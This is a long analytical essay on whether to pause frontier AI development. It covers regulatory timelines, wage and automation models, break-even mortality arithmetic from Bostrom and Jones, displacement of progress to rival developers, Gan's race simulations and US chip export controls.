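Legislators have sometimes paused AI rules while the technology continued to develop. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to begin a year later.

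Six days before the first of these deadlines, an amending law moved them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One of the main reasons was that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow sixteenfold during the 16 months added to the first deadline.

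The delay is weaker evidence about laws on frontier models, because the postponed duties mostly concern how organisations use AI. The EU's duties for companies that make general-purpose models began in August 2025. Some American states have moved faster still. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Amodei says Illinois also passed a transparency law in 2026. Such laws are relatively quick to apply because they mainly require companies to disclose what they do, so officials don't have to decide how safe a model must be.

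A pause that waits for new institutions could become very long. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, every delay in writing the new federal department's rules would extend the halt. That would give AI companies a reason to help the department finish, but give anyone who wanted a permanent ban a reason to slow it down. If the pause had a fixed end date instead, companies could wait for it to end, and the rules might not be ready by then.

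A government would also have to act quickly enough to impose the pause. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* argues that only government can restrain companies that face competition and large debts, and that it must act faster than it has in the past two centuries. Marchant's preferred answer to slow legislation is soft law, meaning standards and codes that nobody is legally required to follow, though he concedes in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that it may be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". The White House accord of September 2026 is an example of soft law that was agreed quickly but is not legally binding.

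### Whether slow adoption already gives society time

Narayanan and Kapoor think society already has much of the time that supporters of a pause want. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread through the economy as electricity and computers did. *Lab vs. Life* quotes their view that AI's transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades".

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes several stages that a better model has to pass through before it changes much: new methods, products built on them, early adoption and wider adaptation. In an example from a review on the legal website Jotwell, a company creates a new language model, someone turns it into a better tool for legal research, and law firms then have to be persuaded to use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that because benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed,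 not when it is developed", people have many chances to intervene and need to worry less about the speed of progress.

This argument is strong for harms that grow with ordinary use. If software rejects job applicants unfairly, the damage grows as more employers buy it, and regulators can still act after the first complaints. A pause on training would help little, because employers would keep adopting existing models.

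The argument that slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt is much weaker for attacks. A criminal group doesn't have to retrain its staff or persuade an insurer before using a new model, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. The attack on Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI had not released. If their use inside OpenAI counts as deployment, there was almost no interval between development and deployment.

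Kapoor and Narayanan propose to meet these faster harms with resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. They want governments to pay for security testing at schools and hospitals, reward people who report flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They are wary of "extraordinary interventions", which restrict people before any harm has occurred, place the burden on companies that did not cause it, or bypass normal democratic processes. A pause passed by Congress would avoid the last objection but probably not the other two.

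The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. This history is a fair warning about banning a general tool because criminals might use it. But encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that can design viruses protects no one until somebody has built a defence with it.

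Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have neglected resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. The US federal government is bad at all of this, they argue, while restricting a few companies is comparatively simple. They warn that governments that do not invest heavily in resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective measures. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, though they expect any restriction on access to gain only a few months before similar models are widely available. That could be long enough to repair a widely used program, but a hospital that cannot install the repair would also need money and staff.

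## Jobs, incomes and the cost of waiting

Workers also need time to adapt to AI. A slower transition could protect their wages while companies invest and people change jobs, but it would also postpone higher incomes and new medicines. A pause on frontier AI might postpone these benefits without protecting wages, because companies would keep automating work with existing models.

### Why the speed of automation affects wages

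*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages might change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can perform every task people can. The model divides all work into small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do the simpler tasks, and they become able to do more complex ones over time. Doing a lot more of one task is little use without more of the others, just as a restaurant gains little from extra cooks without extra waiters.

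Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes them down by sending displaced workers to compete for those tasks. Investment helps workers, because the more machines an economy has for automated tasks, the more it needs people for the rest. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital, meaning machines, buildings and chips, grows relative to automation.

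With Korinek and Suh's values, the wage is:

w = 0.5(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and K is capital per unit of labour. At the start, Φ is 61 per cent and K is 4.6. The formula works until Φ reaches K/(K + 1), which is 82 per cent at the starting value of K. Beyond that point, so few purely human tasks remain that some people have to do the same work as machines, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

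The table applies the formula to a rise in Φ from 61 to 80 per cent. It assumes that capital grows by 6 per cent a year, whereas in the full model households choose how much to invest.

| Time taken to reach 80% | Capital by then | Wage by then (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 44 |
| 3 years | 5.5 | 58 |
| 10 years | 8.2 | 103 |
| 20 years | 14.8 | 205 |

An immediate jump to 80 per cent automation cuts wages by more than half, while spreading the same change over ten years leaves them slightly higher than at the start. But if automation stopped at 80 per cent, capital would keep growing, and the wage would reach 103 in year ten even on the fastest path. Going slowly would spare workers some very bad years but would not change where wages ended up. If machines could do everything, the wage would fall to 36 no matter how long the change took.

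Korinek and Suh's own simulations show the same pattern. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse in that scenario too, then start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

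The single household in this model gets much richer even when wages collapse, because it owns all the capital and the economy grows by 18 per cent a year after full automation. Real people own very different amounts of capital, and someone who lives on a salary and has no savings would get nothing from the boom unless a government or a relative shared the gains with them.

Korinek and Suh also ask what a government would do if it cared only about wage growth. In the 20-year scenario, it would not restrict automation until year 14 and would then slow it. With their parameter values, the best long-run pace for wage growth is to automate 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and anything above 18 per cent makes wages collapse. Slowing automation reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost all the output it could have had. Workers could be better off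 if the government allowed full automation and paid them a share of the proceeds, though they would then depend on the government to keep paying.

The result also depends on what else AI changes. If AI also automates research, new technology can lift wages again, and slowing AI down could hurt workers. If land or minerals are scarce, wages can fall even at an ordinary pace of automation. When a fixed supply of minerals earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years. Nobody knows which of these futures is closest to what will happen. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek advises governments to choose policies they can adapt as they find out.

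### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford updated their "Canaries" study, under a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement". They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Companies can shrink a young workforce by hiring fewer people as well as by cutting jobs, so the figure does not mean that 19 per cent of these workers lost their jobs.

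Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Both could have reduced hiring of young programmers even without AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of chatbot use with Danish employment records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. The Yale Budget Lab (2025) found that the mix of American jobs was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

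Those studies mostly cover a period before AI agents could do hours of work on their own, so they are better evidence about 2024 than about 2026. A national average can also hide a sharp fall in a few entry-level jobs. The Stanford gap is a good reason to worry about people starting their careers in jobs exposed to AI, but nothing yet resembles the general collapse in Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios.

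American companies are also adopting AI fairly slowly. The share using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, measured by the same Census Bureau question both times, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach 50 per cent. This is only a rough guide to automation, because a company that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated half its office work.

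### Whether a pause would slow job losses

During a frontier pause, employers could keep automating any tasks that existing models can already do. Suppose those models can do 40 of an office's 100 tasks, and the office has automated 10 of the 40 and automates five more each year. If the models stopped improving, the office could continue at that pace for six years before it ran out of tasks to automate, so a one-year pause would not save any jobs there.

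Better models also make adoption easier. An employer may reject a system that gets one invoice in 20 wrong but accept one that gets one in 2,000 wrong. A pause would slow automation in jobs where reliability is the obstacle, but have little effect on it where the obstacle is old software or a reluctant manager.

A pause could even speed up some job losses. Korinek and Suh consider a case in which AI can do a group of tasks but there are not yet enough chips to replace everyone who does them. Each additional chip then displaces people and lowers wages until machines have taken over the whole group. After that, more compute raises wages again. If developers stopped training and used their chips to serve customers instead, they might bring on the job losses and lower wages sooner.

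Workers would gain more from a pause if the next models were about to automate a lot of work at once, because companies could build up capital beforehand. In the earlier example, an immediate jump to 80 per cent automation lowers the wage to 44. The wage would fall to 49 if the jump came after a one-year pause, and to 69 after a five-year pause. The gains would be this large only if investors kept building at the same rate while the technology they hoped to profit from was on hold.

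A government that wanted to protect jobs could act directly on how AI is adopted. It could subsidise training for new graduates, or reserve some work for people, as many societies may want to do with judges and priests. These measures would help protect jobs from existing models as well as future ones.

### Countries without AI companies

Poor countries could lose work to AI without gaining much of the income. If a call centre in Manila loses its contract to an AI system run from California, the Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them, while the new revenue goes to an American company. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China, whose governments can tax them to support displaced workers, but the Philippine government mostly can't.

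Many people also lack what they need to benefit from AI. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. A hospital needs reliable electricity and staff who can tell when a model's advice is wrong, and a start-up needs compute it can afford. Models that work badly in local languages are less useful even to people who have a phone.

A pause would stop the best models from improving. Existing ones would probably get cheaper, so people in poorer countries could catch up in using them. But a pause would not pay for power lines or nurses' training, and the companies that already own most of the chips would still own them when it ended. Without that funding, the gap between richer and poorer countries might stay almost as wide.

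The poor also have a lot to lose from a delay, because they suffer most from diseases and shortages that better technology could reduce. But new inventions often reach them late. From 1996, drug combinations made HIV a manageable illness for many patients in rich countries, yet a decade later most Africans who needed the drugs still weren't getting them. Distributing the drugs earlier would have saved many more of those patients than inventing them a year earlier. If AI produces new medicines, a year's pause could mean poor patients get them a year later, but governments could make up for the delay by paying for faster distribution.

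### The break-even point for a year's delay

About 170,000 people die every day, a figure that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses to argue against waiting too long. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the 8.3 billion people now alive. Suppose AI could prevent all these deaths but might also kill everyone. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a delay and q the chance after a year's delay. The expected share of today's population that survives is 1 − p without the delay and 0.993(1 − q) with it. Waiting saves lives if:

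p − q > 0.007(1 − q)

A year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points, or by somewhat less if the remaining risk is high. Reducing the risk from 10 to 9 per cent would save about 30 million lives on average, after subtracting deaths during the wait. Reducing it only to 9.5 per cent would result in a net loss of about 11 million lives.

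This simple result depends on several assumptions:

- The AI ends all deaths, from every cause and in every country, as soon as it arrives. If it could prevent only half of them, the break-even point would be about half as high.
- A catastrophe kills everyone at once, and launching the AI is the only thing that can cause it.
- Every death counts equally, whether the person is 8 or 88, and people not yet born do not count.
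- Nothing matters except survival, so the AI's other benefits, such as higher incomes, count for nothing.
- A year's pause delays the AI by exactly one year. No other developer builds it sooner, and no sudden advance afterwards makes up the time.
- The death rate stays the same during the pause. Existing AI models do not make the world more dangerous, and doctors do not find other ways to save more people.

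Counting future people changes the answer most. If 99 future people were counted for each person alive today, and a delay did them no harm, the break-even point would fall to about 0.007 percentage points. A pause in which researchers learned nothing would not break even at any death rate. A fall in risk from 10 to 4 per cent, as in Gan's illustration of a year of safety research, would far exceed the break-even point, but the productivity of that research is an assumption.

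### Why Bostrom favours a short wait

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching would then raise life expectancy if x, the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, is below 97 per cent, because (1 − x) × 1,400 would be more than 40.

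This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would put the limit at 33 per cent. The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting, so the 97 per cent figure does not mean that people should accept such a risk if waiting could reduce it.

Bostrom's later models include the effect of safety research on the risk of launching. In these models, the best delay is usually zero or a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very fast research favours an early launch because the danger soon falls. Very slow research often does too, because people would die while waiting for little improvement. The longest delays are best when the speed of research is between these extremes. Delays also lengthen if people value the near future more than the distant future, or would turn down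 a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

He would rather hurry to build the system and then pause briefly before using it widely, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to move fastest in the weeks and months after researchers have the finished system to study. Test results could then shorten or lengthen the pause. This is a reason not to pause training early, but the plan works only if researchers can study the finished system safely and its owners are willing to hold it back when they are closest to the rewards of using it.

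Bostrom also overstates how deadly waiting is in the short run. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, more than three times the actual death rate of about 0.7 per cent. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of the risk of dying falls late in that period. The actual death rate is therefore the better guide for a delay of a year or two, and it justifies waiting somewhat longer than his model does.

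People would also disagree about the best date. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in a given year, so a year's delay benefits that person if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying would want a reduction of nearly 10 percentage points. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor would favour an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and cannot wait as long.

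In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another objection, raised in an online discussion, is that people care about more than how long they live. Many would accept an earlier death to give their grandchildren a better chance, and Bostrom's main calculations leave this out. He replies that he examined only one part of a fuller moral view and would not defend it as the whole. That is fair, but it means nobody should treat the 97 per cent figure as a policy.

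### Jones on growth and the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much danger people should accept for faster economic growth. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. If using AI for another year makes everyone 10 per cent richer but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the risk is equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of consumption (1 per cent times six). That is less than the gain, so the extra year is worthwhile. If the chance were 2 per cent, the equivalent loss would be 12 per cent, and people should stop at once.

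As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In Jones's example, where using the AI carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly as they get richer, they should stop after 40 years, when they would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If it falls faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a 4 per cent risk.

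Jones then considers a single, immediate risk that people must accept to raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster.

| γ | AI leaves the death rate unchanged | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Wealth alone justifies little risk when γ is 2 or 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent. Longer lives justify much more risk because they directly offset the danger of dying. Bostrom accepts much more risk than Jones mainly because he expects AI to extend life far more. Both find that poorer people should accept more risk, in Jones's case because extra income would improve their lives more.

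Jones's calculation compares using AI with not using it, and he notes that a delay might be better if it made AI safer. Houlden's extension of the model (2024) adds a pause as an option. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was better than not pausing in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they should accept less risk than his table suggests.

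### Slow adoption instead of a pause

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly different parts of the economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In the model, people are unsure whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one makes them more confident that none is. If a disaster does come, some industries won't be able to go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and usually speed up later.

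In an invented example, an industry produces 100 a year with its old technology and 120 with AI. If a disaster struck and the industry could not switch back, the harm would reduce its net output to −60 a year. If people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and the old technology improves by 1 per cent a year and AI by 2 per cent, being unable to switch back would cost about 4,500 in today's terms.

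People start out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is the kind of technology that leads to disaster. If it is, a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year and a 50 per cent chance of trapping the industry. The expected loss is 1 per cent of 4,500, or 45 a year, which is more than the gain of 20, so the industry should wait. After ten years without a disaster, the believed chance falls to 8.4 per cent and the expected loss to 19. That is less than the gain, so the industry should then adopt if nothing else has changed.

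Faster progress can be a reason to wait longer. If AI improved by 4 per cent a year instead of 2, the harm would grow faster, and the expected loss after ten years would be 36. The benefits would also grow so quickly that missing the first few years would hardly reduce their total. Bostrom concludes instead that great benefits are a reason to wait less, because people in his model die while they wait. Acemoglu and Lensman count output and damage but not those deaths.

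Their argument supports restricting particular uses of AI more than it supports a general halt to training. Companies adopt AI too quickly because they do not pay for all the harm they cause, so a government could tax risky uses or ban AI from the most dangerous industries until the risk was low enough. These measures could also protect workers from the effects of existing models, which a frontier pause would not.

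Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's dangers at the same speed however many industries use it. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if people learn mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because they discover problems sooner. This is a good argument for trying AI in an accounts department, where people can correct its mistakes, but it does not apply to a catastrophe that nobody survives.

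## Where development goes when one actor stops

Estimates of the harms and benefits of a year's delay usually assume that nobody else builds the AI in the meantime. Opponents of a pause expect others to carry on the work. If they are right, a company or country that stops alone bears the harms of waiting but gains little safety.

### How the argument works

Suppose the leading company stops training new models but keeps selling the ones it has. Its customers stay at first, but many can switch within days once a rival releases something better. Researchers who joined to build the best models may leave for a company that still does, and investors may follow them. Methods are even harder to keep from rivals. Some are already in published papers, departing staff remember others, and a rival can imitate some abilities by training its own model on the leader's outputs.

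Compute moves less easily. The leader keeps its data centres and can use them for safety research or to serve customers, so a rival gets those chips only if the leader sells or rents them. But a rival with growing revenue can outbid the leader for new chips.

According to the argument, the follower uses these resources to catch up with the leader and then pass it, which leaves a less careful developer at the frontier. This is plausible because a company willing to stop alone is probably more cautious than most, but the next company in line may be nearly as cautious.

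### How much development has to move

The displacement rate is the share of the progress the leader forgoes by pausing that others have made by the time the pause ends. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability scale and would have gained five points a month. By pausing for a year, the leader forgoes 60 points. If the best model anywhere scores 130 when the pause ends, others have made 30 of those 60 points, and the displacement rate is 50 per cent. A follower's progress from 70 to 100 doesn't count, because the world already had a model at 100.

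| Rival when the leader stops | Rate after one year | Rate after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the leader, gains 5 points a month | 100% | 100% |
| Six months behind, gains 5 points a month | 50% | 75% |
| Six months behind, takes a year to catch up, then gains 1 point a month | 0% | 10% |

The speed of displacement matters as much as the eventual total. In the middle case, a six-month pause would displace nothing, because the rival would only just have reached 100 when the pause ended.

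A high displacement rate is also not enough to make a pause harmful. If *D* is the displacement rate and each point of progress is *r* times as dangerous when the rival makes it, the pause adds danger only if *D* × *r* is more than 1. For example, if progress is twice as dangerous in the rival's hands, the rival would have to make more than half of the forgone progress for the pause to add danger. Anything that safety researchers learned during the pause would raise that threshold.

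This calculation even counts the rival's progress against the pause when the rival might have made it anyway. If the rival would have built the same system a few months after the leader, it creates that danger whether or not the leader stops. Opponents of a pause can answer that a leader with a better system could have defended everyone against the rival's, but that argument depends on the defence working.

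### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

The model that Gan used to study a year's delay treated the developer as if it had no rivals. An extension adds a follower, whose capability F_B grows like this:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

*F* is the leader's capability, so the term in brackets is the gap between them. Diffusion is the spread of the leader's methods through papers, staff, open models, copying or theft, and it closes a share δ of that gap each month.

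On the scale above, a follower at 70 might gain five points a month, one from its own research and four from diffusion. While the leader also gains five a month, the gap stays at 30. If the leader halts at 100, diffusion fades as the gap closes. At 85 the follower gets only two points a month from the leader's work, and near 100 it gets almost none. It covers the first 15 points in just under four months and needs more than eight for the rest, so it takes about a year to close a six-month lead.

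If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. In the example, *u* is 4 and δ is 4/30, which gives 12.1 months. After that, the follower has nobody to copy and advances one point a month.

In Gan's full calibration, compute keeps growing and better models speed up research. The model assumes that a follower six months behind a halted leader needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's worked example and calculated that they fit together if the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, a share nobody has measured.

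The next table keeps the six-month lag and varies how much the follower depends on the leader.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |
| None, and the follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months |

A follower with equal compute needs less than six months to catch up because the leader had fewer chips when it made the same progress. The 12-month follower's own research is worth only what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. For a follower that copies nothing and has a fifth of the leader's compute, Gan's formula gives just under nine months. Relying on a year's grace therefore means assuming that the follower is either very short of chips or much worse at using them.

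### How far behind the followers are

American opponents of a pause usually have China in mind as the follower, and China probably has far more than 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters put about three quarters of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a ratio of five to one. Several companies split each country's share, so the ratio is only a rough guide to what either country could do with a single national programme.

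Open models, which anyone can download, give another measure of the distance, since many of the best are Chinese. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks.

These figures describe followers chasing a leader that is still moving. How long they would take to catch up if the leader stopped depends on how much of their progress comes from their own research. By the constant-speed formula, a four-month lag would take four months to close if followers do all their own research, and about eight months if they get 80 per cent of their progress from diffusion. A seven-month lag would take seven to 14 months.

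The lags measured on public tests may also be inaccurate. The leader can have stronger models it hasn't released, although a follower may have some too. Followers can also train for well-known tests, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are in ordinary use.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to separate copying from research. The Chinese company released this reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed a comparable one, o1. OpenAI had not published its method, so DeepSeek had to work out much of it alone. But DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked, which spared it some dead ends. OpenAI also said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had stopped before o1, DeepSeek would have had neither advantage.

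### What rivals released in autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in August 2026, and OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models again in September. Google, which had not joined them, introduced Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October. On 28 October it announced a successor, Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) called Google's strongest model. Google made Carbon available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026) and introduced Gemini 4 Neon eight days later (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

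Google says Carbon went straight to the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking based on many tests, with a score of 59. OpenAI and Anthropic had led the index for most of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. The lead changed hands about a month after OpenAI's September stop.

However, the pause by Google's rivals did not prompt it to start building these models. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google had said in July that work on the next generation was under way, in its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". Google would probably have released similar models that autumn even without the pause. Its rivals also remained competitive. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model, two days before Google announced Carbon. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2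 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* reports that by mid-November, Google's own comparison gave Neon 61 points on the index, against 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

Nobody can calculate a displacement rate from this, because nobody knows what OpenAI and Anthropic would have released without their pauses. The episode is still good evidence that one company cannot stop the frontier from advancing when its competitors are almost as advanced. A competitor only has to carry on with its existing plans, as in the top row of the first table, without speeding up or poaching anyone. The episode is much weaker evidence of what would happen if every American company stopped, because the nearest rivals would then be further behind.

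Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon is also weak evidence that a reckless developer takes the lead when another stops. Google took the same kinds of precaution as OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave Carbon to selected cybersecurity specialists first, planned to extend access to trusted partners and took part in voluntary testing with the US authorities, according to Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. However, general release came less than two weeks after the announcement, which left defenders little time.

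The worry fits Moonshot AI better. The Beijing company launched its most capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and planned to make it free to download in early November, PYMNTS reports. Once people had downloaded the model, Moonshot could not recall it.

### When a leader's caution raises the total risk

Gan also tests what happens if the leader adopts safety rules while the follower races. The follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. The chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 per cent when the leader keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling, and to 68 per cent when it has to wait before using new models for research. But the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises.

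The table gives that combined chance under two assumptions. In the middle column, the first country to build an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using that AI for defence. In the right-hand column, the other country carries on until it has built one too.

| What the leader does | First arrival ends the danger | Both countries finish |
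|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Waits before using new models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Pauses for the first 12 months and moves the compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Puts 5% of compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout | 41% | 86% |

The ceiling and the wait do badly in the middle column because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower nearly catches up, so the world spends extra months with two very dangerous programmes instead of one. A pause at the start does much better because it uses up the lead while the models are still fairly safe.

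These figures are illustrative, and they are based on the 75 per cent starting risk, which many experts would reject. The alarming result also depends on assuming that the first to arrive makes everyone safe. Without that assumption, the ceiling leaves the risk at 99 per cent and the wait lowers it slightly. Someone who doubts that a winner could or would shut down its rival's dangerous AI therefore has little reason to think these rules make things worse.

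Even so, the middle column is a problem for anyone who wants to wait until the last stretch to slow down, as the AI Futures Project does, unless the follower agrees to slow down too. It is also a problem for Amodei's proposed waiting period, because he needs a reason to expect that China will not catch up during the waits.

### Spending a lead and protecting it

Amodei's reason is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. thezvi agrees and thinks the American lead is even larger, especially if what matters is whether China would push the frontier much further after catching up. A country can be very good at matching existing models but slow to invent the next one. In Gan's calibration, a follower that has caught up loses its source of ideas and moves at only 13 per cent of the speed the leader could reach.

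In Gan's model, a leader could cut capability research from half of its compute to 0.85 per cent and still finish first, after 47 months instead of 18. But the follower would draw level just as the leader finished, and the combined risk would be 72 per cent, not much lower than the 80 per cent of a full-speed race. A smaller cut, to 2.5 per cent, would bring the risk down to 57 per cent. Staying in front is therefore a poor test of whether a slowdown has gone too far, because most of the danger can come from the follower well before it overtakes.

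When a developer does less frontier work, its followers also have less to copy. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he wants Anthropic to lead because a leader can move other companies towards safer practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He adds in a footnote that companies not in front can also influence others this way to some extent. A developer that paused and fell to second place would therefore lose some, but not all, of its influence over the others.

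The leader can also make its lead last longer. In Gan's calibration, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Better security against theft would slow diffusion, and chip restrictions would slow the follower's research. Security looks more valuable here partly because Gan assumes a follower that relies so heavily on diffusion. Chip restrictions would matter more against a follower that did most of its own research.

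But secrecy can also keep safety methods from the people who need them most. If the leader pauses for a year and both countries finish, the chance of catastrophe is 94 per cent when the follower relies on its own weak safety research, and 47 per cent when it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A leader should therefore share methods that make AI safer and keep secret those that make it more capable, as far as it can tell them apart.

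Export controls are the main way the United States tries to slow Chinese developers. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, the government restricted those a year later, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, agreed in July to resume them, and said in December that Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved buyers. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries or buy smuggled ones, and Huawei makes its own.

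The controls have probably slowed China without stopping it. DeepSeek reported training the model behind R1 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's slower chips, which shows how much a skilled team can do with limited hardware. Hardware still matters, though, because the same team could have run more experiments with more chips. Amodei backs three bills to tighten the rules, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The last would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location, which would make smuggling harder.

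Supporters of a pause can use the same controls, because each month the controls add to China's catch-up time is a month American companies could stop without losing the lead. But the controls act slowly on a country that already has large data centres, and they give its government a strong reason to build its own chip industry. They would help more with a pause that begins in a few years than with one that begins tomorrow, provided Chinese chipmakers had not caught up by then.

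### Whether it helps to arrive first

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) disputes the displacement argument's assumption that the winner of a race gets to decide what happens next. It argues that a country that races may lose, set off a war, or build a system that nobody can control. In the last case, it makes no difference to the winner or the losers whose laboratory the system came from.

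Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race could make war more likely. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they cannot measure AI capability in the same way, so two rivals might each believe they would win a war. A government might also fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a false fear can still make a government quick to fire in a crisis. A race would also push armed forces to automate more decisions, leaving people less time to correct mistakes.

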